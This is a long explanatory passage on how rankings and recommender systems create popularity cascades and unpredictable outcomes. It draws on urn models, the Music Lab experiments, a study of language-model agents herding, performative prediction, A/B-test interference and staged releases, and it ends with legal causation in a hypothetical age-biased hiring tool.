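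The experiment also tested ranking when people made the final choice themselves. Some people saw the items in random order, and others saw an order set by ChatGPT, with or without personal information. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were, while delegating the final choice had a much larger effect. People could browse the whole catalogue and had to choose at least ten items, which probably weakened the effect of position.

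Testing for monoculture among delegated choices also requires a sensible baseline. Two people who each picked 12 of 150 films at random would have about one in common. Real people usually have more in common because some films are much more popular than others, so an overlap of three or four would be weak evidence that a shared model was responsible. A better baseline is the overlap when the same people choose for themselves, as in the experiment.

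Matz and colleagues suggest that delegating choices to agents could change who people become. Neither study followed people after an agent had chosen for them, so the results show a change in what the agents selected but not whether anyone's tastes changed.

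## Testing whether the outcome could have been predicted at all

Choices can become linked without a shared model if each person sees what earlier people chose. If a shop sorts its kettles by sales, an early sale moves a kettle up the list, where more people see it. Some of them buy it, which moves it higher still. Researchers call this a cascade, a run of choices in which each person follows earlier choosers, so an early lead grows.

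A company whose ranking set off a cascade may say that nobody could have known which kettle would become the most popular. This can be true even if the company understands its software perfectly. To check, an investigator has to find out how much the result would vary if the process were repeated from the beginning.

### Two identical songs

The simplest model of a cascade is the Pólya urn, which dates from the 1920s. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats. The same rule can describe two equally good songs, A and B, that start with one vote each. Each new voter picks a song with probability equal to its current share of the votes.

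The first voter is equally likely to pick either song. If that voter picks A, A has two of the three votes, so the next voter picks A with a chance of 2/3. The chance that both voters pick A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both pick B is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they pick different songs.

All results stay equally likely however many people vote. If n people vote, the chance that A gets exactly k of their votes is

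[k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!] × [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] = 1/(n + 1)

where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The left bracket is the chance of any one sequence of votes that gives A its k votes, and the right bracket is the number of such sequences.

After 100 votes, a 99–1 result is therefore as likely as 50–50. In about half of all runs, one song gets at least 75 votes. If the voters tossed coins instead of following each other, that would happen less than once in a million runs.

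As more people vote, A's share settles toward a fixed value. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives the classic result that this value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who knew the complete rule and the starting votes would still predict the winner correctly only half the time.

You couldn't tell from a record of the votes that the winner was lucky. According to *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016), the urn gives the same results as a process in which someone first picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, and every voter then independently chooses A with chance p. If A gets 70% of the votes, the record looks the same as it would if 70% of people had preferred A all along.

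Predictions improve quickly once voting begins. The song that gets the first vote has a 75% chance of finishing ahead in the long run, and a song that leads 7–3 after ten votes has an 89% chance. If the first voter had picked the other song, the two songs' chances would have been reversed, so each song's chance of winning differs by 50 percentage points depending on one arbitrary vote.

### Running history more than once

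Real songs differ in quality, and real people have their own tastes. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) uses the example of Harry Potter, which eight publishers rejected. If someone attributes its success to luck, fans will reply that it must have been what readers wanted. To settle the argument, we would have to rerun history several times from the day of publication. If the book succeeded every time, its qualities would explain its success, but if it often flopped, luck must have played a part.

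The parallel-worlds design does this on a small scale. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, called worlds, and offer every world the same options. People see how often others in their own world have chosen each option, but nothing about the other worlds. All counts start at zero. One additional world shows no counts, so its members choose independently, and an option's popularity there serves as a measure of its appeal.

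The researchers then measure how much an option's market share, m, differs between worlds:

u = average of |m in one world − m in another|, over all pairs of worlds

U = average of u over all options

Suppose three songs get 50%, 30% and 20% of the downloads in one world, and 20%, 30% and 50% in another. The differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, so the unpredictability, U, is their average, 20 points. With eight worlds, U is averaged over all 28 pairs.

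Groups of people who choose independently still differ a little by chance, so the researchers randomly split the independent world into two halves, calculate U between them, and repeat this 1,000 times to get a baseline. Only unpredictability above that baseline is evidence that people's influence on each other changed the result.

### Forty-eight unknown songs

The best-known use of this design is Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On its website, 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

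Each of the two experiments had one independent world of about 1,400 people and eight influence worlds of about 700 each. In experiment 1, the influence worlds showed download counts, but the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In experiment 2, the most downloaded songs came first in a single column. The table uses figures from Salganik and Watts. Its measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them.

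| | Experiment 1: counts, random order | Experiment 2: counts, most downloaded first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the current top song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Inequality in the independent world | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality in the influence worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

Every influence world was more unequal than the independent world in the same experiment. Unpredictability was also higher with counts than without them. It was about 50% higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, although chance could explain that difference. The comparison between the experiments is weaker than the comparisons within them because the page layout changed from a grid to a column and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%.

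A song's appeal still affected how well it did. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and concluded that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. According to the experiment's supplementary material, at least half of the participants listened to no more than one song. A good song that few people tried early on could therefore stay unnoticed for some time.

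### Whether better songs catch up

Salganik and Watts tested the effects of false popularity in another experiment, *Leading the herd astray* (2008). In two worlds, they let real download counts build up and then inverted them. The most popular song swapped counts and list positions with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on for all 24 pairs. The false counts increased downloads of the less appealing songs.

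But the better songs recovered, as van de Rijt (2019) found in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a paper whose title van de Rijt reused for a 2022 handbook chapter. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had put the less appealing song ahead. In every one of these pairs, the better song's share of the pair's downloads then grew. In the second half of the experiment, people downloaded the original top song 75 times in one world and 99 times in the other, compared with 74 and 58 times for the song that had replaced it. The experiment ended before all the better songs had caught up. (This reanalysis was possible because Salganik's project page, *musiclab*, links to all the data.)

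According to Van de Rijt, an inferior option can stay on top only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its current share. Suppose only 15% of people would choose song A on their own, but by luck 95% of the early choosers picked it. If people give equal weight to their own taste and to earlier choices, 55% of the next group will choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If that group is as large as the first, A's overall share falls to 75%, so only 45% of the following group choose it, and its lead keeps shrinking.

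In the Pólya urn, the chance of choosing a song equals its share, which only just meets the condition. If even a few voters ignore the counts, the lead eventually disappears. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* mentions a related urn in which the share always ends at one half.

The correction can still be too slow to matter. Suppose one voter in ten tosses a coin and the rest follow the counts. If a song has 80% of the first 100 votes, its share will still average about 65% after 100,000 votes. If half the voters toss coins, its average share will fall to 65% after about 400 votes. A songwriter whose contract depends on the first month's sales may gain nothing from a correction that takes years.

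Van de Rijt looked for self-correction in the original Music Lab data by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing the songs' ranking in each half with their ranking in the independent world. The later half matched better in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. In experiment 1, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. A random sample of the same number of independent downloads reached 0.79, so the correction was almost complete. In experiment 2, where popular songs came first, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still short of the random sample's 0.75. Van de Rijt describes both experiments as close to fully corrected, which seems to overstate the correction in experiment 2.

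The popularity counts may even have helped good songs. Van de Rijt suggests that early participants had no guide to 48 unknown songs and often missed the best ones. Later participants mostly tried popular songs, which by then tended to be good.

In an experiment by Goeree and colleagues, people also copied others less than they should have. Participants guessed which of two urns a ball came from. Each person saw one ball privately, along with everyone's earlier guesses. After several people have made the same guess, it makes sense to copy them and ignore your own ball, so a mistake can persist. But when about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, only 77% of the next guesses were wrong.

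Van de Rijt ran an experiment long enough for the shares to settle. Internet users made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers or two pieces of music, after the less appealing option had received an artificial lead. In every trial, the option that people preferred when choosing alone eventually became the more popular one.

These experiments all let people find and choose the unpopular option. Van de Rijt excludes cases where limited shelf space or media attention hides it. Many machine rankings hide options by cutting off the bottom of the list or placing items too far down for most people to reach. If nobody sees a good kettle, nobody can correct its low sales. A company that relies on self-correction should therefore have to show that customers reached the lower-ranked products.

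### The same experiment with language models

AI agents increasingly respond to each other's choices too. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could already know them, and gave each agent an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music.

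An agent saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent started. Every model had 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, with titles in random order and no counts;
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, with counts and titles in random order;
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents each, with counts and the most recommended titles first.

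To measure how far a world moved from the models' independent judgement, the researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in the influence world, q is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all songs. The researchers add half a recommendation to every song's count so that no share is zero. D is zero if every song has the same share in both worlds.

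The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios exaggerate how much further the shares moved, because D grows faster than the shares move. Suppose two songs split the recommendations equally in the independent world. A 60–40 split then gives a D of 0.020, and an 80–20 split gives 0.193. The second D is nearly ten times the first, although the shares have moved only three times as far.

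Unpredictability also rose. Under strong influence, an average song's share differed by about 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model, compared with about 0.3 points between two halves of the independent world. The 2.4-point difference is larger than the average share itself, which is 2.1% with 48 songs. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

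Under weak influence, each agent saw the titles in a new random order, so the results there show that the counts alone were enough to change what the models recommended. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that agents were more likely to pick popular songs and more likely to recommend them after reading the lyrics. By contrast, in Krumme and colleagues' analysis, popularity affected only which songs people tried.

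### The first thirty agents

In each influence world, the researchers compared the songs' shares among the first 30 agents with their shares among the remaining 690. They also compared each song's share in the influence worlds with its appeal in the independent world. The table gives both correlations.

| Population | Weak influence: appeal | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: appeal | Strong influence: first 30 |
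|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than appeal did when influence was strong. The pattern was most extreme in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, where later agents reproduced the early shares almost exactly and appeal had little to do with the result.

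The comparison with people is less clear than it looks in the table. Thirty people in Music Lab made only about 35 to 42 downloads in total, spread over 48 songs, while 30 agents assessed 120 songs, so the human sample was probably noisier and a worse predictor. The models' independent choices were also more concentrated than people's, so 30 agents would have predicted the rest fairly well even without seeing any counts.

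### Stronger models and self-correction

More capable models followed the crowd less. The correlation between a model's score on a general index of ability and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation was just short of statistical significance. Models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Thirteen models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from that of size or training.

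Greater ability did not make self-correction reliable. Using van de Rijt's method, Hashemi and colleagues again found that later human choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. The models' choices moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. The experiment stopped at 720 agents per world, so it can't show whether the models would have corrected themselves later.

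Letting agents examine 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, and divergence fell for every model. Unpredictability fell less, from 2.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Making the models' answers less random did not help, and average divergence among the eight models without reasoning rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

The agents may have differed from people partly because the experiments differed. Agents read lyrics, while people listened to recordings. Agents had to pick exactly four songs and then recommend them, while people could try as many as they liked and keep the ones they downloaded. No human group has done the new version of the experiment, and Hashemi and colleagues say a matched human experiment is needed to rule out these explanations.

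The agents in each world were also copies of a single model, with different personas to give them some variety. A market where several companies' agents shop alongside people could behave differently. Mixing models might dampen a cascade if the models disagree about which songs are good, or leave it unchanged if they all respond to the same counts.

The strong-influence worlds can't isolate the effect of order, because the popular songs came first, their counts were visible, and the instructions told the agents how the list was sorted. Since most of the models had less position bias than people, position alone probably explains less of the models' behaviour than of people's. The researchers propose listing the least popular songs first. An agent that follows the counts would then choose from the bottom of the list, while one that prefers early positions would choose from the top.

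### What was predictable, and when

It is much easier to predict how concentrated success will be than which item will win. In a third Music Lab experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people who were mostly older and more international than the earlier participants. Inequality in the influence worlds was about as high as in experiment 2, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

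Among the language models, average inequality rose from 0.45 in the independent worlds to 0.71 under weak influence and 0.79 under strong influence. It rose for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. A shop that starts sorting its products by sales can therefore expect sales to become more concentrated, even if it can't predict which products will gain.

Salganik and Watts also measured how well a record company could have predicted each song's success. They first predicted that every song would get an equal share of downloads. They then predicted the shares from those in the independent world, which is like having the results of a very thorough market test. This reduced the total error by only 16% in experiment 2. The reduction was 38% in experiment 3, perhaps because its participants listened to about twice as many songs, so fewer good ones went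 unnoticed.

Success in one market was almost useless for predicting success in another. Compared with assuming equal shares, using results from experiment 3's influence worlds to predict experiment 2 reduced the error by 2%, while predicting in the other direction increased it by 3%.

The overall winner can still be predictable when one option is clearly the most appealing. Van de Rijt notes that the same song was the most popular in seven of the eight influence worlds of experiment 2. The size of its lead and the order of the songs below it were harder to predict. An investigator should therefore ask exactly what a company says it could not foresee. The company might reasonably have expected a product to come first without knowing whether it would take 10% or 30% of sales.

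Failure was easier to predict than success, because the least appealing songs rarely did well in any world. That holds only if the choosers have their own preferences and act on them. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, appeal was so weakly related to popularity that even an unappealing song could have done well after a lucky start.

A claim that nobody could have predicted the winner should also say when the prediction would have been made. Before the first vote in the Pólya urn, each song has an even chance of winning, but after ten votes the leader may already have an 89% chance. In the strong-influence worlds, the first 30 agents, about 4% of the total, largely settled the result for several models. A company that could not have named the winning kettle at launch may therefore have been able to name it by the end of the first afternoon. An investigator should ask for each day's counts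 and rankings and a record of who was watching them.

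## Forecasting a ranking's effects before release

Before a company releases a new ranking, its engineers usually test it on records of past choices. They hide some of the records, train a model on the rest and check whether it puts the hidden choices near the top of each person's list. This costs little and puts no customers at risk. A live test may need millions of users and several weeks to detect a small effect, according to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025). Companies therefore save live tests for the few rankings that do well on past data.

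But people could only choose from what the old ranking showed them. Suppose a shopper bought kettle A but would have preferred kettle B, which the shop had listed on page six. The test gives a new model credit for putting A first and none for putting B first, so it favours models that repeat the old ranking's mistakes.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked such tests against two sets of much fuller feedback. In one, 51 users of the film site MovieLens had judged a large pool of films. In the other, 1,411 users of the video app Kuaishou had watched almost all of 3,327 short videos. The researchers ranked about a hundred versions of recommendation models by the ordinary test and by the fuller feedback. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they match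 and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For films, τ was at most 0.43, so the two tests agreed on which of two models was better in just over 70% of pairs at most. For videos, τ lay between −0.59 and −0.17 however the researchers set up the ordinary test, so a company that relied on that test would have picked the worse of two models more often than the better one. The video result may be partly an artefact, because the researchers treated the share of a video watched as a rating, which may have hurt some models in the ordinary test.

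A company can at least test which of its measures are reliable. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, used a live experiment at the online shop OTTO to see which scores on past data were associated with more clicks and sales.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even complete records would show only how people behaved under the old ranking. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A shop that expects a kettle to sell well may list it first, and more people then buy it. Other predictions prevent the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and gives them extra care, so that they don't need to return.

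In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source, and developers look for the model with the lowest average error on them. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average error on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

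Here z is one case, such as a day's sales of a kettle, ℓ is the error on that case, and E means the average. Because θ appears twice, a company can lower this risk either by predicting existing behaviour better or by making behaviour easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, which has the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, calls changing the behaviour "steering", even if no particular seller gains.

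Companies usually respond to changed behaviour by collecting new data and retraining the model on it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its own use produces the same model.

Suppose a shop predicts a kettle's daily sales and lists the kettle higher when the prediction is higher. On average,

sales = 10 + 0.5 × last prediction

Ten people a day would buy the kettle even if the shop predicted no sales. Each predicted sale adds 0.5 actual sales, because a higher prediction gets the kettle better placement. The shop starts with a prediction of 0, and each time it retrains its model, it sets the new prediction to the average daily sales since the last retraining. The table also shows the results if each predicted sale adds 1.2 actual sales instead.

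| Times retrained | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| Prediction with 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 |

If each extra predicted sale brings in 0.5 real sales, the predictions approach 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and each retraining halves the remaining gap. If it brings in 1.2, every step is larger than the last and the predictions never settle. In a real shop, growth would stop when the kettle reached the top of the list or sold out, and the formula would no longer hold.

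Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ρ = εβ/γ < 1

where ε is how far the data move when the settings change, β is how strongly a change in the data alters the pull of training on the model, and γ is how sharply the error rises around its lowest point. For a single prediction with squared error, β/γ is 1, so ρ is simply the slope, 0.5 or 1.2. The proof also requires the error to change smoothly and to have a well-defined lowest point.

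### Why a stable model looks accurate

At the stable point, the shop predicts 20 sales a day and sells 20, so comparing the predictions with the sales reveals no fault in the model. But the kettle would have sold only 10 a day if the shop had predicted zero sales, so its placement caused half of the sales. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data that result from their use never contradict their predictions.

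To measure its own influence, the shop has to sometimes place products differently from what it would do based on its predictions. On randomly chosen days, it could place the kettle as if it expected 10 sales instead of 20. Average sales on those days would be 15, so lowering the prediction by 10 lowers sales by 5, which gives the slope of 0.5.

A model can reduce its error by influencing people more. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a cooking video. Suppose 70% of keen cooks and 30% of other people would finish the video if the system predicted 50% for everyone. Suppose also that for each percentage point a group's prediction moves away from 50%, the share who finish moves a fifth of a point in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% for cooks and 25% for others, and those are the shares who finish.

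Another model predicts that 83% of cooks and 17% of others will finish the video. The actual rates are 77% and 23%, but the model's average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Its error is lower because it has made the two groups more predictable. A company that chooses models by their error after release therefore has an incentive to widen the difference between the groups.

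Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model becomes PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which is a set of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own. No efficient general method is known for either problem. The result holds even with squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. The kettle example is easy only because it involves a single number, whereas real models have many settings that interact.

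In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this obstacle by letting the company choose at random among several models. They use "no-regret" learning methods, whose average error over time comes close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A random mix of the models such a method produces is approximately stable, no matter how people respond.

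Their result also covers cut-offs, where a small change in a prediction can make outcomes jump. Suppose a school helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less, and students graduate only if they get help. If the model predicts 0%, everyone gets help and graduates. Retraining then gives 100%, the help stops and nobody graduates, so the prediction flips between 0% and 100% forever. A stable mix would predict just below 50% half the time and just above 50% the other half. Half the students would graduate, and no fixed prediction would have a lower error.

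A ranking can be stable without being good for anyone. The school's stable mix leaves half its students without a qualification that all of them could have had.

### Two rankings in one market

A live test avoids some of these problems because people respond to the new ranking itself. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users the old ranking and others the new one, then compares the results. But both groups share the same stock and sellers, so each group's ranking can affect the other group's results, a problem called interference.

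*A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments* (Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan, 2022) explains interference with an example of two customers and three hotels that have one room each. Ranking 1 lists the hotels as A, B, C, and ranking 2 reverses the order. A customer books the first hotel listed with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/8, unless the room is already taken.

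If both customers see ranking 1, they compete for hotel A. The earlier customer books it with a chance of 1/2. The later one can book it only if it is still free, so the chance falls to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The average is 0.375. In an A/B test, the other customer sees A in third place and seldom books it, so the customer with ranking 1 books it with a chance of 0.469. Over all three hotels, there are 0.781 bookings per customer in the test, but there would be 0.711 after a full release.

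The test therefore overstates bookings by 10% for ranking 1, and by the same amount for ranking 2, which is its mirror image. The company would correctly conclude that neither ranking beats the other, but it would expect too many bookings from whichever it chose.

Goli and colleagues then studied a real travel site that had tested a ranking called Genesis against changing sets of other rankings, without ever giving it to everyone. Genesis's results varied with the share of users who had it, which shouldn't happen without interference. To estimate the effect of a full release, the researchers relied on hotels whose position under Genesis was close to their average position across all the rankings in the test. Hotel B in the small example meets this condition, and the A/B test estimates its bookings correctly.

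By this estimate, one test overstated clicks by 15.2% and bookings by 28.5%. In the next test, which gave Genesis to many more users, the error was −3.4% for clicks and 10.5% for bookings. Because the site never fully released Genesis, nobody could check the corrected figures against real results. The method also assumes that demand for a hotel depends on its own position and features, not on the hotels listed near it.

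The models that rank items for the two groups may also share training data. If a new ranking promotes recent posts, its users click on more of them. The old model learns from those clicks and begins to promote recent posts too, as *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains. The difference between the groups can then shrink even though the new ranking has a large effect. Training each model only on its own group's data prevents this but gives each model less data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) compares three designs that reduce the problem and finds drawbacks in all of them.

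Some newer designs divide the market into separate groups. In two-sided isolation, the platform randomly assigns both creators and viewers to groups, and viewers see only posts by creators in their own group. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the losses this design causes on a short-video platform. They gave every group the same ranking, so any difference had to come from the design.

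The isolation applied to new and little-known posts. Viewers who could see such posts from only 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on them than viewers who could see posts from 70%, and finished 19.0% fewer. In a group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the time fell by 29.8%. The effects on the whole feed were roughly a tenth as large. In a real test, viewing would fall by about the same amount in both groups, so the comparison between them would still be mostly valid. But it would be made in a market with less to watch than the one the company will launch in.

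Shen and colleagues estimate the loss as 1 − p^(1/α), where p is the share of creators in each group and α depends on how far the best posts stand out from the rest. For viewing time, α was 14.9, so keeping the loss below 5% requires each group to have 0.95^14.9, or 47%, of all creators and viewers. For finished posts, α was 9.2 and each group would need 62%, which two groups can't both have. The formula underestimated the loss in the 2% group, predicting 21.3% for viewing time, so very small tests may lose even more than it predicts.

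*Prioritized Ranking Experimental Design Using Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Platforms* (Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian, 2025) describes an experiment that tests changes to the items, such as higher prices, rather than a new ranking. No items are hidden, but some users see the changed items first and others see the unchanged items first. In a simulation based on Expedia searches, a general price rise lowered the booking rate by 5.0 percentage points, and the design estimated a drop of 4.7 points. Comparing changed and unchanged hotels gave an estimate of 9.1 points, because customers could switch from one to the other.

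### Effects that take longer than the test

Sellers and creators have little reason to adapt to a ranking that only a few users see. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a new thumbnail format on the gaming platform Roblox. A/B tests before each of its two releases found no significant benefit, but later analyses found one both times. Creators had updated their images to suit the format, which may explain the gain. Changes to the ranking formula also did better after release than in tests.

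Zheng and Zhao conclude that small tests often favour the existing ranking. They give no figures, and other changes on the platform could have contributed to the later gains. In the Genesis study, by contrast, the test made the new ranking look too good. A company therefore can't correct for a small test by always adjusting the result in the same direction.

Users also adapt to a ranking. Some on X, for example, apparently followed accounts that the algorithm showed them. A test that ends before users adapt will miss the effect, and withdrawing the ranking later may not undo it.

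The ranking model can also learn from the test itself. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign of sleep reminders, meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. Luo argues that the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and that the recommender learned from the resulting data to show more of it. The effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

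Since few companies can wait years for a result, researchers simulate longer periods. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulated two years of shopping and listening, starting from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They retrained eight recommenders every month on the simulated choices and varied how often people took a recommendation, from never to always.

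With every recommender, each simulated person's choices became less varied over the two years, as they returned more and more to the same few items. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, had reported that the feedback loop made individual choices more varied. The 2026 paper calls such gains illusory because they come from comparing only the final results at different rates of use.

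That comparison is more useful, though, for deciding what the recommender caused. Variety fell along a similar path whether the simulated people took many recommendations, few or none, so much of the decline probably came from how they chose for themselves. After two years, Last.fm users who took more recommendations made more varied choices than those who took fewer, while on Amazon the difference was small.

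The simulation gives stronger evidence that recommendations made demand on Amazon more concentrated. With the SpectralCF recommender, the Gini coefficient for products rose from 0.71 when nobody took recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. Raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut those of electrical outlets by 86%. On Last.fm, overall concentration changed much less, so a company shouldn't apply a forecast for one market to another. The simulated customers also chose by a formula the researchers wrote, and real customers may get bored sooner.

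### Releasing a ranking in stages

A staged release lets a company check its forecast while it can still change its plans. Zheng and Zhao recommend increasing the share of users who get the new ranking in steps, including one at 50%, and continuing to check after launch. The other shares in this plan are examples.

| Stage | Users with the new ranking | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | None | Which candidates are clearly too weak to try |
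| Identical rankings in both groups | None | Whether the test design itself creates differences |
| Small test | 5% | Whether there are serious faults or large immediate effects |
| Equal split | 50% | Whether the effect changes as more people get the ranking |
| Release with a comparison group | 95% | Whether slower effects appear as sellers adapt and models retrain |

Before the small test, the team should write down what it expects at each stage, with a range for every figure. The forecast should cover sellers, low-ranked products and complaints as well as clicks. Because of cascades, the team can be more confident about how concentrated sales will become than about which product will win. Fybish and Susnjak suggest assessing how strongly a model's predictions influence outcomes and how serious the consequences could be, then matching the level of human or technical control to both.

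The company should randomly choose which users get the new ranking and, for a small sample of products, where they appear. The random placements let it measure the slope in the kettle example, which it can't learn from the accuracy of its predictions. Comparing stages of the release helps reveal interference. Suppose the new ranking raises bookings by 4% when 10% of users have it and by 3% when 50% do. If the effect keeps falling in a straight line, a full release will raise bookings by only about 1.75%. The season may also have changed between stages, so testing both shares at the same time in similar cities is safer.

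An investigator may need to reconstruct all this later, so the company should log:

- the model version, its weights and the data that trained it;
- the options it considered, their scores and the order each user saw;
- which users, sellers and products chance assigned to each group;
- prices, stock and changes to listings during the test;
- the original forecasts, any warnings from staff and the reasons for each decision to continue.

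The team should also set its stopping rules in advance, such as a limit on the rise in returned goods or on sales lost by small sellers. If it checks twenty measures at the usual 5% significance level, it will get one false alarm on average even if nothing has changed, so it should choose a few that matter and retest marginal results. It should also watch how much predictions change with each retraining. In the kettle example, successive predictions change by 10, 5 and 2.5 when the slope is 0.5, but by 10, 12 and 14.4 when it is 1.2. If the changes keep growing and nothing outside the shop explains them, the team should stop retraining and hold the ranking fixed while it investigates.

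Stopping the test is easier if the company has kept the old model and a copy of its training data from before the test. Otherwise, the company may restore the old ranking only after it has been trained on the behavior of people who used the new one. Either way, sellers who have left may not come back.

Even a careful release can miss rare harms. If a ranking seriously harms one user in 10,000, there is about a 61% chance that a test on 5,000 people will include no such case. Effects on opinions won't appear in the logs. After the release, the 5% of users who keep the old ranking still see sellers and prices that the new one has influenced, so their behavior no longer shows what the market would have been like without it.

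The forecast also depends on who is choosing. Updates to AI agents have changed which products they buy from the same listings, so a shop with many AI agents as customers may have to repeat its tests even if it hasn't changed its ranking.

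## Deciding who is answerable for the outcome

A ranking can cause a loss for which nobody has to pay. Nobody has a general right to a high place on a list, so a court must first find that the defendant broke a legal duty. It may then have to decide whether the loss would have happened without the breach, whether the defendant should have foreseen that kind of harm, and whether someone else's later choice relieves the defendant of responsibility. The details vary by country, American state and type of claim.

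### A vendor, an employer and a recruiter

Suppose Jonas, who ranked eleventh when the software passed on ten names, is 54. A vendor trained the software on the employer's current staff, most of them under 40, and it takes points off for an early graduation date. If it had scored all 200 applicants without that deduction, Jonas would have ranked eighth. The vendor released the software even though its tests had shown that older people got lower scores. The employer set the limit of ten and never asked about tests. The recruiter read the ten files she received and hired Marta.

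Lawyers call the counterfactual test "factual cause" and apply it to each party's conduct. The vendor's deduction was a cause of Jonas's exclusion because the recruiter would otherwise have read his file. The employer's limit of ten files was also a cause, because she would have read his file if the limit had been eleven, though a limit of ten is lawful in itself. The recruiter did not cause his exclusion if she had no way to open the eleventh file.

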